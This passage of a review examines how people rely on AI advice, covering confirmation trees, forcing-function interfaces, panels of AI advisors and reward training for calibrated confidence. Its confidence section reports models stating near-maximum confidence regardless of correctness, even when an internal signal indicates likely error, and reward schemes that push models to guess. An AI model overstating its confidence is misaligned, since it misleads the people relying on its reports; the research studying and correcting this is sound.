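When errors are independent, the tree is right 82.6% of the time, more often than either the person or the AI. An advised person is right 75.4% of the time, less often than the AI alone. In the last column, we replace the tiebreaker's 70% accuracy with the rates Berger and colleagues observed. The tree's accuracy then falls to 79.6%, still better than AI-as-advisor but very slightly worse than the AI alone.

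This is only an illustration, because the observed rates are averages over 10 datasets in which people and AI systems had different accuracies. But it shows how much the result depends on the tiebreaker's accuracy when the AI is wrong, which is 70% in theory and was 47% in practice.

### When people and AI make the same mistakes

This drop probably occurs because cases that mislead an AI, such as a blurred X-ray, tend to mislead people as well.

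The tree is sensitive to shared errors because it works like a vote among two people and an AI. For the tree to be right, at least one person must be right when the AI is right, and both must be right when it is wrong. Suppose each person is right in 75% of the cases that the AI gets right but only 50% of those it gets wrong, which still makes their overall accuracy 70%. At least one of the two is then right in 1 − 0.25² = 94% of the cases the AI gets right, and both are right in 0.5² = 25% of the cases it gets wrong. The tree's accuracy is 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 25% = 80%, the same as the AI's, so shared errors have removed the whole benefit of the tree.

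When the person and the AI tend to make the same errors, they also agree on a wrong answer more often, and the tree accepts those answers without another opinion. We calculate that the two agreed on a wrong answer in about 10% of cases in Berger and colleagues' data, compared with the 7% or so that would have been expected if their errors had been independent.

In a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated different amounts of overlap between people's decisions and the AI's. The tree was most likely to beat both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people when the AI was slightly more accurate than people and the overlap was small. When people and the AI made nearly identical decisions, the tree could never beat both.

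The companion paper also tested the tree on six real datasets. On all six, the tree beat the majority vote, by 2.3 to 10.4 points, but was less accurate than the AI alone. Two people who are both wrong can outvote an AI that is right, so the tree loses much of the benefit of a very accurate AI. If people are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 9% of cases, and the tree would be right only 91% of the time even with a perfect AI.

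A hospital that uses the tree should therefore look for a tiebreaker whose mistakes differ from the model's. The second doctor is a better check if she examines the patient. If she reads only the record that the model processed, she won't know about the swollen calf and may well choose pneumonia for the same reason the model did.

### The price of a second opinion

The tree needs a second person whenever the first disagrees with the AI. This happened in 20% of cases for expert colonoscopists and 49% for fake hotel reviews. In the worked example, the rate is 14% + 24% = 38%, so the tree uses an average of 1.38 people per case.

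The extra work makes the comparison with AI-as-advisor somewhat unfair, because the advised person never got a second human opinion. Part of the tree's gain could come from the additional person, and Berger and colleagues did not test an advised person with the same help. The companion paper's comparison with a majority vote is fairer to the human side. In the worked example, a majority vote would be right 78.4% of the time and need an average of 2.42 people per case, since a third person votes only if the first two disagree. In the six datasets, the tree needed 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than the vote.

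The tree therefore makes most sense where an organisation already pays for two opinions. For example, European guidelines recommend that two radiologists independently read each mammogram, and a model could replace one of them in the first round. The tree adds work where one person currently decides alone, and its value there depends on how serious mistakes are.

The results depend on who breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues divided people into low, middle and high performers in the datasets where the same people had worked with and without AI. When a high performer broke the tie, low performers gained 17 points over AI advice and high performers gained 5.6. When a low performer broke the tie, all three groups did one to three points worse than with AI advice. Since the tiebreaker sees only the disputed cases, a department could reserve its most experienced doctor for them.

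The tree's higher average accuracy also hides a serious weakness. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 percentage points less accurate than advised people and 17.2 points less accurate than people without AI. When the AI was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than advised people. If these differences stayed the same, the AI would have to be right at least 53% of the time for the tree to be more accurate than AI-as-advisor. Most useful models are right that often overall, but perhaps not for every group of patients.

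A missed clot can kill, whereas a false alarm may lead only to an unnecessary scan. The companion paper shows that the tree can take this difference into account, because a model that outputs probabilities can be set to report a clot at 20% instead of 50%. The tree would then catch more clots and raise more false alarms. If the model always reported a clot, the tree would become a rule that either doctor can raise the alarm alone.

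The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody in these datasets was using the tree. Berger and colleagues reconstructed its decisions from the answers of people who didn't know anyone would combine them. In a real hospital, the first doctor might take less care because a colleague will settle any disagreement. The second would know the case is disputed, and might examine it more closely or ask what the model's answer was. These effects could make the tree better or worse, so it needs a live trial.

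### Trying a problem before asking the AI

The tree suits questions with two possible answers. It's much harder to apply to an essay or a treatment plan, because two good answers may have little in common. Someone using a chatbot at home also has no second person to break a tie. For this kind of work, the practical choice is when to open the chatbot.

Several studies suggest that students learn more if they try a problem first. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, describe an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which students read a language model's explanations of maths problems. The explanations helped most in a later test when students had attempted the problems before reading the explanations. *Struggle First, Prompt Later* (2025) reports that students retained more statistical knowledge when they answered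 questions before using ChatGPT, though the benefit depended on the type of task. In creative writing, Qin and colleagues found that people had more original ideas when they could use a model only in the second half of the task than when they had it throughout.

*Access Timing as Scaffolding* (2026) tested a program that learned when to give students access to a chatbot. These students learned more than those with unrestricted access. They may also have learned more than students with no access, but the evidence for this is weaker. The comparison with no access matters because the benefit over unrestricted access could simply mean that students learn more with less AI.

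Zhi and colleagues tested whether the best order depends on how much time people have. They asked 393 participants to read a set of documents, some more trustworthy than others, and write an essay defending a decision about a civic problem. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout or not at all.

With 30 minutes, people who started alone wrote better essays than those who had the chatbot from the start, and they remembered more of the documents. With only 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays. Extra time greatly improved the work of people who started alone but did little for the others, probably because people need time to read and think before their own reasoning is more useful than the chatbot's summary.

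The people who started alone include those who never had the chatbot, so the result supports working independently more clearly than it supports adding AI afterwards. The essays measured how well people reasoned, not how they responded to wrong advice, so we can't tell from them whether starting alone would have helped anyone catch the chatbot's errors.

Asking everyone to answer first would therefore cause problems in jobs where time is short. A doctor with half an hour for a complicated case could reasonably write down her own diagnosis before consulting a model, but the same rule might make her decisions worse in a crowded emergency department. She also may not notice which order suits her. When Zhi and colleagues asked participants to rate their own critical thinking, their ratings hardly differed between the groups, even though the quality of their essays did.

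## Which interfaces make people check the AI, and at what cost?

A doctor in a crowded emergency department may not have time to write down her own diagnosis before seeing the model's. Designers have tried other ways to get people to check an AI's answer, by changing when it appears, how much reasoning comes with it, or what people must do before accepting it.

Researchers call a step of this kind a cognitive forcing function, because it makes a person think before accepting an AI's output. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt doctors who may have settled on a diagnosis too quickly. With AI advice, it takes several forms:

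| What the interface does | Why it might make people think |
|---|---|
| Delays the AI's answer | People start to form their own answer while they wait |
| Shows the answer only on request | People who ask for advice may pay more attention to the reasons for it |
| Gives part of an explanation | People have to work out the rest |
| Asks about assumptions or alternatives | People have to look for weak points in the AI's approach |

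### Carbohydrates on a plate

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied forcing functions to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, suggested replacements, and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar it would taste. For a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

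Two ordinary interfaces showed all this immediately, and one of them added the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs made people wait 30 seconds, click a button to see the suggestion, or answer before they saw it. These are the ingredients that people chose to remove when the AI was wrong:

| Choice | No AI | Ordinary interfaces | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
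| The AI's wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |
| A different wrong ingredient | | 27% | 26% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by a quarter and more than tripled the share of right choices, but people who never saw the AI's advice still did far better on these meals. Participants also had to choose the best replacement. For the decision as a whole, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, which was not statistically significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a delay works better than a button.

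Forcing also did not improve accuracy across all the meals. People found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. We calculate that when the AI was right, accuracy was about 67% with forcing and 72% without. This five-point drop may be due to chance, but some drop would be plausible, because people who question advice more will sometimes reject good advice. If these rates held elsewhere, forcing would raise overall accuracy only when the AI was right less than about 80% of the time. With a more accurate AI, forcing could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice did much more harm than ignoring right advice.

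### Did people dislike being forced to think?

The evidence that people least like the designs that most reduce overreliance is weaker than it sounds, though later papers often cite this experiment for that trade-off. On five-point scales, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 compared with 2.64), but found the task about equally difficult with both. They trusted the AI slightly less with forcing and were slightly less keen to use the system often, but neither difference was significant.

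The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues doesn't show that a design has to be unpleasant to be effective, though some users will certainly resent a 30-second wait. The researchers rely mainly on correlations. The more people liked and trusted the system, the worse they did on the meals that the AI got wrong. That could happen because an effective design annoys people, but also because trusting people follow wrong advice whatever the interface.

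### Why an explanation may not help

The ordinary interfaces in this experiment gave people the information they needed to catch the AI's mistakes. A suggestion was wrong if the AI's list of ingredients left out the main source of carbohydrates on the plate, but few people seem to have compared the list with the plate.

Buçinca and colleagues argue that most people don want to spend the effort to check every explanation, so people rely on a general impression of how competent the AI is. An explanation makes the AI look more competent even if nobody reads it closely, so people accept more of its advice, right or wrong. This would explain why written explanations barely changed how often people overrode wrong advice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Chatbots may make the problem worse. De Jong (2026) points out in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*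 that fluent reasons can make a wrong answer seem credible.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) propose that people decide whether checking an explanation is worth the effort. They had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer much easier to check. Explanations saved people little work on easy mazes.

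Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, and a person loses 30 minutes later for each mistake they miss. A check that catches every mistake then saves 3 minutes on average, so people would reasonably skip it if it took 5 minutes. An explanation that cut the check to 1 minute would make it worthwhile, but one that took 5 minutes to read would not. If the AI were wrong only 2% of the time, even the 1-minute check would take longer than the 36 seconds it saved.

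On this account, people who ignore explanations aren't necessarily lazy or biased, and a designer can help by making mistakes easier to spot. In the meal experiment, the interface could have marked each recognised ingredient on the photograph, so that an unmarked heap of rice would stand out. Fok and Weld's weak image classifier was likewise useful because its explanations let people recognise every correct answer. But an explanation can't help much if the person has no way to check it. For example, a list of the X-ray features behind a diagnosis of pneumonia doesn't reveal that nobody recorded the swollen calf.

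### Leaving part of the explanation out

If people skim a full explanation, they might think harder about an incomplete one. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in which each link had a length. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received an AI's suggested solution, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

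Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This counts against the idea that withholding information makes people more careful. If having to reason out the missing part had helped people catch more errors, partial explanations should have reduced overreliance more than full ones.

The result does fit the account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, because both tasks have answers that people can check. Suppose an AI suggests a route with links of 4, 3 and 5, a total of 12. If the explanation also lists a rival route with links of 6 and 4, people can see that the rival is shorter, at 10. Leaving out the rival's lengths would only make the mistake harder to find. Partial explanations might work better where people can't easily verify a full one and tend to accept it because it looks polished, but these experiments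 don't test that.

De Jong also reports that people engaged with the partial explanations when they felt able to solve the problem themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. If this is generally true, partial explanations will help least with the people who are least able to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Questioning an AI's plan

Many AI tools now write a plan before they carry out a long task, and users are supposed to notice if the plan is wrong. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing functions help users do this. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or analysing product reviews, each with a plan and a draft that GPT-4o had written in advance. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error (a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps), and the drafts followed those plans.

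Participants read the plan and the draft, rated how ready they were to use, and then did one of these exercises:

- **Assumptions:** choose a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed, from a list of options or in their own words.
- **What if:** pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** do the assumptions exercise, then the what-if exercise.
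- **None:** click a button to proceed.

Afterwards they rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers counted the feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error, or if it pointed out no errors in work that had none.

People who examined assumptions overrelied on the AI least, and those who considered what-ifs overrelied most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who did no exercise. This shows only that examining assumptions worked better than considering what-ifs, which may have had no effect or even increased overreliance. The paper nevertheless presents examining assumptions as the most effective way to reduce overreliance.

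The statistical analysis adds to the doubt. The researchers also estimated accuracy after adjusting for differences between tasks and participants:

| Exercise | Participants | Accuracy before adjustment | Accuracy after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 45 | Highest | 33% |
| Both | 59 | Second | 42% |
| None | 60 | Third | 52% |
| What if | 50 | Lowest | 58% |

The adjustment exactly reversed the order, although the paper describes the two sets of results as consistent. It also made people look more accurate on flawed plans than on sound ones, when the unadjusted results show the opposite. One likely explanation is that the adjusted analysis scored right answers as wrong and wrong ones as right. If so, the adjusted accuracy would really be 67% for assumptions and 48% for no exercise. But that is our guess, and until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is poor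 evidence that any of these exercises works better than a plain button.

The two exercises asked for different kinds of thinking, but their questions were also written differently. GPT-4o wrote specific questions and options about the assumptions behind each step, while the what-if questions followed a template. People may simply have found the specific questions easier to work with.

The results on effort are clearer. People found the assumptions exercise significantly less demanding than doing both, and doing both didn't make their feedback significantly more accurate. Yet they rated the combination most helpful. A company that chose forcing functions by asking users what helped could easily pick one that takes longer and does no more good.

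Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people try the assumptions exercise, the what-if exercise and the plain button. Five had concentrated on the draft more than the plan, and the exercises prompted people to go back to the plan and the source documents. One participant who didn't know where to start returned to a single step and noticed that the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have. Six people preferred the assumptions exercise overall, four preferred the what-ifs, and one wanted no exercise at all. Forcing functions are partly meant to interrupt people, but one participant who disliked the what-ifs complained that they "interrupted my thought process".

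### Withholding the verdict

Some designs never give people an answer to accept. Danry and colleagues (2023) turned an AI's explanations into questions. Suppose someone reads that a new law must have reduced crime because crime fell after it passed. They might then see the question, "If crime fell after the law passed, does it follow that the law was the cause?" instead of a statement that the conclusion doesn't follow. In an experiment, the 204 participants spotted faulty reasoning better with questions than with explanations. But the AI was always correct, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a question leads people towards a mistake.

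Something similar seems to help in programming. Ghosh and colleagues describe work by Kazemitabaar and colleagues that compared techniques for keeping learners engaged. The most effective was having learners reason through the steps of a program before an AI revealed its code. This suits teaching particularly well because the purpose of the exercise is the learner's reasoning rather than the finished code.

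Miller (2023) proposes going further with what he calls evaluative AI. The person suggests possible answers, and the system gives the evidence for and against each one without recommending any. If the doctor entered both of her possible diagnoses, she might see this:

| Diagnosis | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Clot | Recent operation | Cloudy patch on the X-ray |
| Pneumonia | Cloudy patch on the X-ray | Normal temperature |

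She can then add the swollen calf herself, which is harder when the screen shows only "pneumonia, 85%". The table also clearly shows that the evidence is mixed.

But the system still chooses which evidence to show. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot could mislead people by selecting true facts, and a one-sided table could do the same. Hiding the verdict can also lead to more errors when the model weighs the evidence better than the doctor does. If she would be right 70% of the time with the table and the model alone is right 90% of the time, a hospital that hides the model's answer to protect her judgement will misdiagnose more patients than one that relies on the model. Miller argues for the design but doesn't test it, so we want trials that measure the loss in accuracy as well as any reduction in overreliance.

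### Asking several AIs

An interface could show someone other AIs that disagree with the first, instead of making them question one AI. Tsuchiya and Baba gave people advice from one, three or five AI advisors, each right 70% of the time. Participants predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. They answered each of 50 questions before and after seeing the advice.

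With three advisors instead of one, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on the dating task. Accuracy on the reoffending task did not improve significantly, and five advisors were not significantly better than one on any task.

Some of this is what we would expect from the arithmetic of voting. If three advisors make independent errors, all three are right 34.3% of the time and all three are wrong 2.7% of the time, so a unanimous answer has a 93% chance of being right. A two-to-one majority has only a 70% chance, the same as a single advisor, because the dissenter cancels out one of the others. The same is true of a three-to-two majority. The table compares these chances with how often participants switched to the majority's answer after first disagreeing with it:

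| Advice | Chance of being right, if errors are independent | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One advisor | 70% | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three, split 2–1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five, split 3–2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |
| Three, unanimous | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Five, unanimous | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |

People were right to give more weight to unanimous advice. But they followed a divided panel less than a single advisor, even though both should have been worth about the same. The researchers didn't test this comparison, though the same pattern appears in all three tasks. Seeing advisors disagree may make people distrust the whole panel, which could explain why five advisors added so little.

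A dissenting advisor made people more independent but no better at telling good advice from bad. When all three advisors on a panel gave the same wrong answer about someone's income, participants who had started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time. When one advisor dissented, they kept it 60% of the time. But when the majority was right and the participant was wrong, a dissenter reduced how often the participant switched to the right answer from 90% to 46%. Adding a dissenter to every panel would therefore prevent some mistakes and cause others.

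Most people probably followed a unanimous panel because they took agreement as evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba think social pressure also explains part of the effect of unanimity, and some participants reported feeling that they had to go along with the majority. But average ratings of pressure from panels were only 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and people who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the six groups that saw a panel in the main experiment. Giving the advisors names, faces and a conversational tone didn't significantly change accuracy or reliance either.

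That makes sense only if the advisors are at least partly independent. If three copies of one chatbot always gave the same answer, their unanimous advice would be right only 70% of the time, not 93%. An interface that shows several opinions should therefore also show how often the advisors make the same mistakes.

### Who benefits from friction?

A common objection to forcing functions is that they mainly help people who already like to think. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition and measure it by asking people how much they enjoy mental effort. Buçinca and colleagues split their participants at the median score. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11% in the upper half, but only from 3% to 6% in the lower half, which was not significant.

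The gap is much smaller for the easier part of the task, finding the right ingredient to remove. The share of people who found it rose from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half. Forcing seems to have helped both groups notice the AI's mistake, but people who enjoy mental effort made better use of what they noticed. The upper half also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the lower half rated them about the same, so a designer shouldn't assume that people who avoid mental effort will object most. De Jong and colleagues similarly found that people high in need for cognition gained more from explanations.

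Having to reason before the AI's answer appears may help a trainee learn, but an experienced doctor who can judge the advice straight away may find the delay a waste of time and insulting. Software could adjust the delay to each user, but de Jong notes that it would then have to assess people's competence, and asks who should decide which professionals need help with thinking.

The delays also add up. A radiologist who reads 60 scans a day would spend half an hour waiting if each result took 30 seconds to appear. She would lose much less time if she spent the wait looking at the scan instead of checking her email. Employers who measure performance by speed will probably notice the lost half hour before they notice any mistakes the delays prevented.

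People may also get used to prompts to reflect. They learn to dismiss warnings that they see repeatedly, and de Jong expects them to do the same with these prompts, giving an acceptable answer without thinking. Worse, they may stop reflecting unless the software prompts them. These concerns rest on analogy, and we don't know how quickly such effects would appear. But the experiments on meals and plans each lasted an hour or less, so they can't rule them out. A trial would need to run for months and then test people with the prompts removed.

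Even a forcing function that kept working would be hard to sell. If two companies offer the same model and one makes users wait, most people will choose the other. A hospital has some reason to accept the delay, because it pays for misdiagnoses and can require all its doctors to use the same system. Someone using a chatbot at home can easily switch to a competitor. De Jong leaves open whether designers, employers or governments should solve this problem, but designers are unlikely to solve it alone.

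Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. If the radiologist's software delayed one result in ten, she would wait 3 minutes a day instead of 30, and she might be less likely to tune the delays out. But the software would have to pick the right cases. If it delayed only the results where the model's confidence was low, it would let through the mistakes the model made with the highest confidence.

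## Can a model be trained to know how sure it should be?

An interface that delays only low-confidence results isn't useful unless the model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Bui's method, in which a model rates its claims before an objection arrives, also depends on this. Developers can train models to rate themselves more accurately, but they first have to decide what counts as a model's confidence.

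### Three signals of confidence

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a probability and then picks one. If its diagnosis for the breathless patient is pneumonia, there are three ways to find out how confident it is:

| Signal | How to get it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability the model gave to the words of its answer | One run, and access to the model's probabilities |
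| Agreement between samples | Ask the question several times and count how often the answer is the same | One run per sample |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | One run |

These can disagree because they measure different things. The token probability depends on the wording as well as the diagnosis. If the model gives 50% to "pneumonia" and 40% to "a lung infection", neither figure shows that it gives 90% to much the same diagnosis. The score also depends on the answer's length and, as *I-CALM* (2026) points out, on how researchers combine the token probabilities. Five tokens with a probability of 90% each score 59% if researchers multiply the probabilities and 90% if they average them.

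*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers who use repeated samples usually compare them by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement. But a model that never receives the results of a physical examination could answer "pneumonia" in all ten of ten samples and be wrong.

A model generates its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer, and it may not match either of the other signals. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It also cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the internal signal that tracks whether an answer is right is separate from the one behind the stated confidence. A model can therefore have an internal signal that its answer is likely wrong and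 still state high confidence to the user.

In tests of open-weight models, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that agreement between sampled answers was about twice as informative as stated confidence, but took about ten times as much computation. Other studies rank the signals differently, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the ranking can change with the method of measurement, even for the same answers. Agreement is probably the best choice for someone who can run the extra computation. Most training research concerns stated confidence, which any chatbot user can ask for.

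### Why later training harms calibration

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The scoring rule is proper, meaning the model does best when its probabilities match the true frequencies. Later stages reward something else, such as correct answers or answers that people prefer.

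Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the damage in six open-weight models on the multiple-choice test MMLU. They used the expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. If 60 answers given at 90% confidence are 80% right, and 40 given at 60% are 55% right, the error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 percentage points. These are the averages for token probabilities, by our arithmetic:

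| Version of the model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| After the first stage only | 68.1% | 6.2 points |
| After later training | 71.8% | 19.3 points |
| After later training, in chat format | 72.9% | 22.0 points |

Later training made the models slightly more accurate but much worse calibrated. The paper cites two explanations. Leng and colleagues found that a second model, trained to predict people's preferences, often scores confident answers highly whether or not they are right. Xiao and colleagues found that training on preferences also concentrates probability on the preferred answer, leaving less for alternatives that may be correct.

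Rewarding a model for correct answers can also make it overconfident. Suppose one answer has a 60% chance of being right and its only rival has 40%. A model that earns a point for each right answer does best by giving the first answer every time. Its samples then all agree and the token probability of that answer approaches 100%, although it is still wrong 40% of the time.

### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

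The chat format added nearly three points to the calibration error, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suspected that models overrate whatever appears as their own reply. To test this, they showed models each of the four options for a question, one at a time. The option appeared either as the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. They then asked in three ways how likely it was to be correct. This is how much higher confidence was, on average, when the option appeared as the model's own reply:

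| Measure of confidence | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying "true" | +15.8 points | +7.6 points |
| A percentage | +18.1 points | +11.2 points |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 points | +22.2 points |

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. In the open-weight models, the total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own replies, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

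At least three of the four answers that the experiment presented as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen. But the effect also appeared, usually more weakly, on questions without listed options. The percentage question referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, which may explain part of that gap. The result seems to conflict with models' tendency to give way when users object, but here the user only relayed an answer without insisting on it.

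As a simple remedy, the researchers suggest presenting the model's answer as though the user had written it, then asking for a confidence rating. This improves calibration without retraining, but the totals above 100% show that much overconfidence remains.

### Why scoring only correctness rewards guessing

Suppose a model earns one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise. A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. The model therefore scores best by guessing whenever it is unsure, and it earns nothing extra for saying that it is guessing.

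One solution is to charge for mistakes. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a rule by Kalai and colleagues in which a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and an abstention still earns nothing. A model with a chance q of being right expects to earn:

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if q is greater than t. With t at 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a guess with a 20% chance of being right loses 2.2 points on average. Marcoccia and colleagues paid their participants under the same rule with t at 50%. The rule encourages a model to abstain when it should, but it doesn't require the model to report its confidence in the answers it gives.

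### A reward for honest confidence

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model state a probability p with each answer. A right answer earned 2p − p², and a wrong one earned −p². If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is:

q(2p − p²) + (1 − q)(−p²) = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so the model earns most by stating its true chance of being right. Suppose that chance is 70%:

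| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | **0.49** |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If a model's stated confidence matches q, the chance that its answer is right, it scores q² on average, so it also gains by finding better answers. A guess with a 20% chance of being right scores an average of 0.04 if the model states 20% confidence, and −0.45 if it states 90%.

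This reward is closely related to the penalty for mistakes. Suppose the model has to state p before it learns t, and its answer counts only if t is below p. If low values of t are more common than high ones, in proportion to 1 − t, the model's average score is 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one. Tan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

The reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier score. The point for correctness is necessary because without it, a model can get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. When Tan and colleagues trained a small model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy on easy maths problems was 0.03%, compared with 95% when they rewarded only correctness.

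Even doubling the Brier penalty can cause trouble. An honest model then expects q − 2q(1 − q), which is negative when q is below 50%, so it does better by giving up on hard questions. On a set of reading questions with some of the source texts removed, this happened:

| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63% | 21% |
| Correctness minus the Brier score | 63% | 20% |
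| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53% | 10% |

A mathematically sound reward can still make a model less accurate. Another reward that passed the researchers' mathematical test cut accuracy on the easier problems in one maths set from 53% to 33%.

### What the training achieved

Guo, Gu and colleagues trained their model on factual questions, with these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
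| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Calibration error | 38.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Wrong answers given at over 70% confidence | 88.6% | 3.9% |

A model that assigned 36% confidence to every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.230. The trained model's lower score of 0.166 shows that it also learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

The paper is less clear about how many errors remained at moderate confidence. It reports the share of wrong answers given at over 50% confidence after training as 34.9% in one place and 3.2% in another. Either figure is a large improvement, but the model had a lot of room to improve because it was initially right only about a third of the time and almost always confident.

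Simpler methods did less well than the reward. Rescaling the untrained model's confidence still left more than half of its wrong answers rated above 50%. Training on examples with suitable confidence ratings removed most of the overconfidence but lowered accuracy from 24.5% to between 21.1% and 22.4%. The reward raised accuracy to 27.4% in the same comparison.

The researchers also trained a model to write a marker in the middle of its reasoning whenever a step seemed unreliable. Together with a small program that controlled when to look up more evidence, this flagged 88% of wrong answers, compared with 15% before training. About 83% of the flagged answers were wrong. The marker could be more useful to a person than a single percentage, because it shows which step to check.

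### A few favourite numbers

This kind of training depends on the model trying several answers with different levels of confidence, so that training can make the higher-scoring ones more common. If the model says "95%" in 99 out of 100 attempts, it has almost no chance to learn that "30%" would have scored higher.

In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found this problem in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Before training, three such models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. One of them still used only a few confidence values after training with the same kind of reward. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

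Their solution is to give the model practice with the full range of confidence first. They sample 50 answers to each question and score each answer 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. Each answer's target confidence is the average of its own score and the share of the 50 that were right. If 20 of the 50 are right, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. The model practises equally on every target value, and it learns reasoning only from the right answers.

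The fix is similar to one that Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for in *Position*, where developers train models on relationships between many answers instead of judging each one separately. Calibration is such a relationship, because no single answer can show whether "70%" was the right confidence to state.

### New subjects and long answers

Wang and colleagues trained on maths, then tested the model on both maths and other subjects, such as trivia and reading comprehension:

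| Training | Maths: accuracy | Maths: calibration error | Other subjects: accuracy | Other subjects: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 59.3% | 34.4 points | 45.4% | 46.9 points |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 31.5 points | 43.9% | 51.5 points |
| Correctness and confidence | 65.3% | 14.5 points | 44.0% | 31.2 points |
| Practice first, then correctness and confidence | 67.2% | 8.6 points | 45.7% | 18.2 points |

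Rewarding only correctness made calibration slightly better on maths but worse on other subjects. Training on confidence helped with both, but even the best version's confidence was off by an average of 18 points outside maths. So if a developer calibrates a model on problems with easily checked answers, its confidence in a diagnosis may not mean much.

Long answers are harder still, because all these rewards treat an answer as either right or wrong. If a report makes ten independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35%. The reader can't tell from either number which claim to doubt. Tan and colleagues mention a proposal by Zhang and colleagues to have the model rate its confidence in every sentence and to reward each rating separately. This would be more useful, but someone or something has to check every sentence during training, and mistakes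 in those checks would distort what the model learns.

### How well calibrated are leading models?

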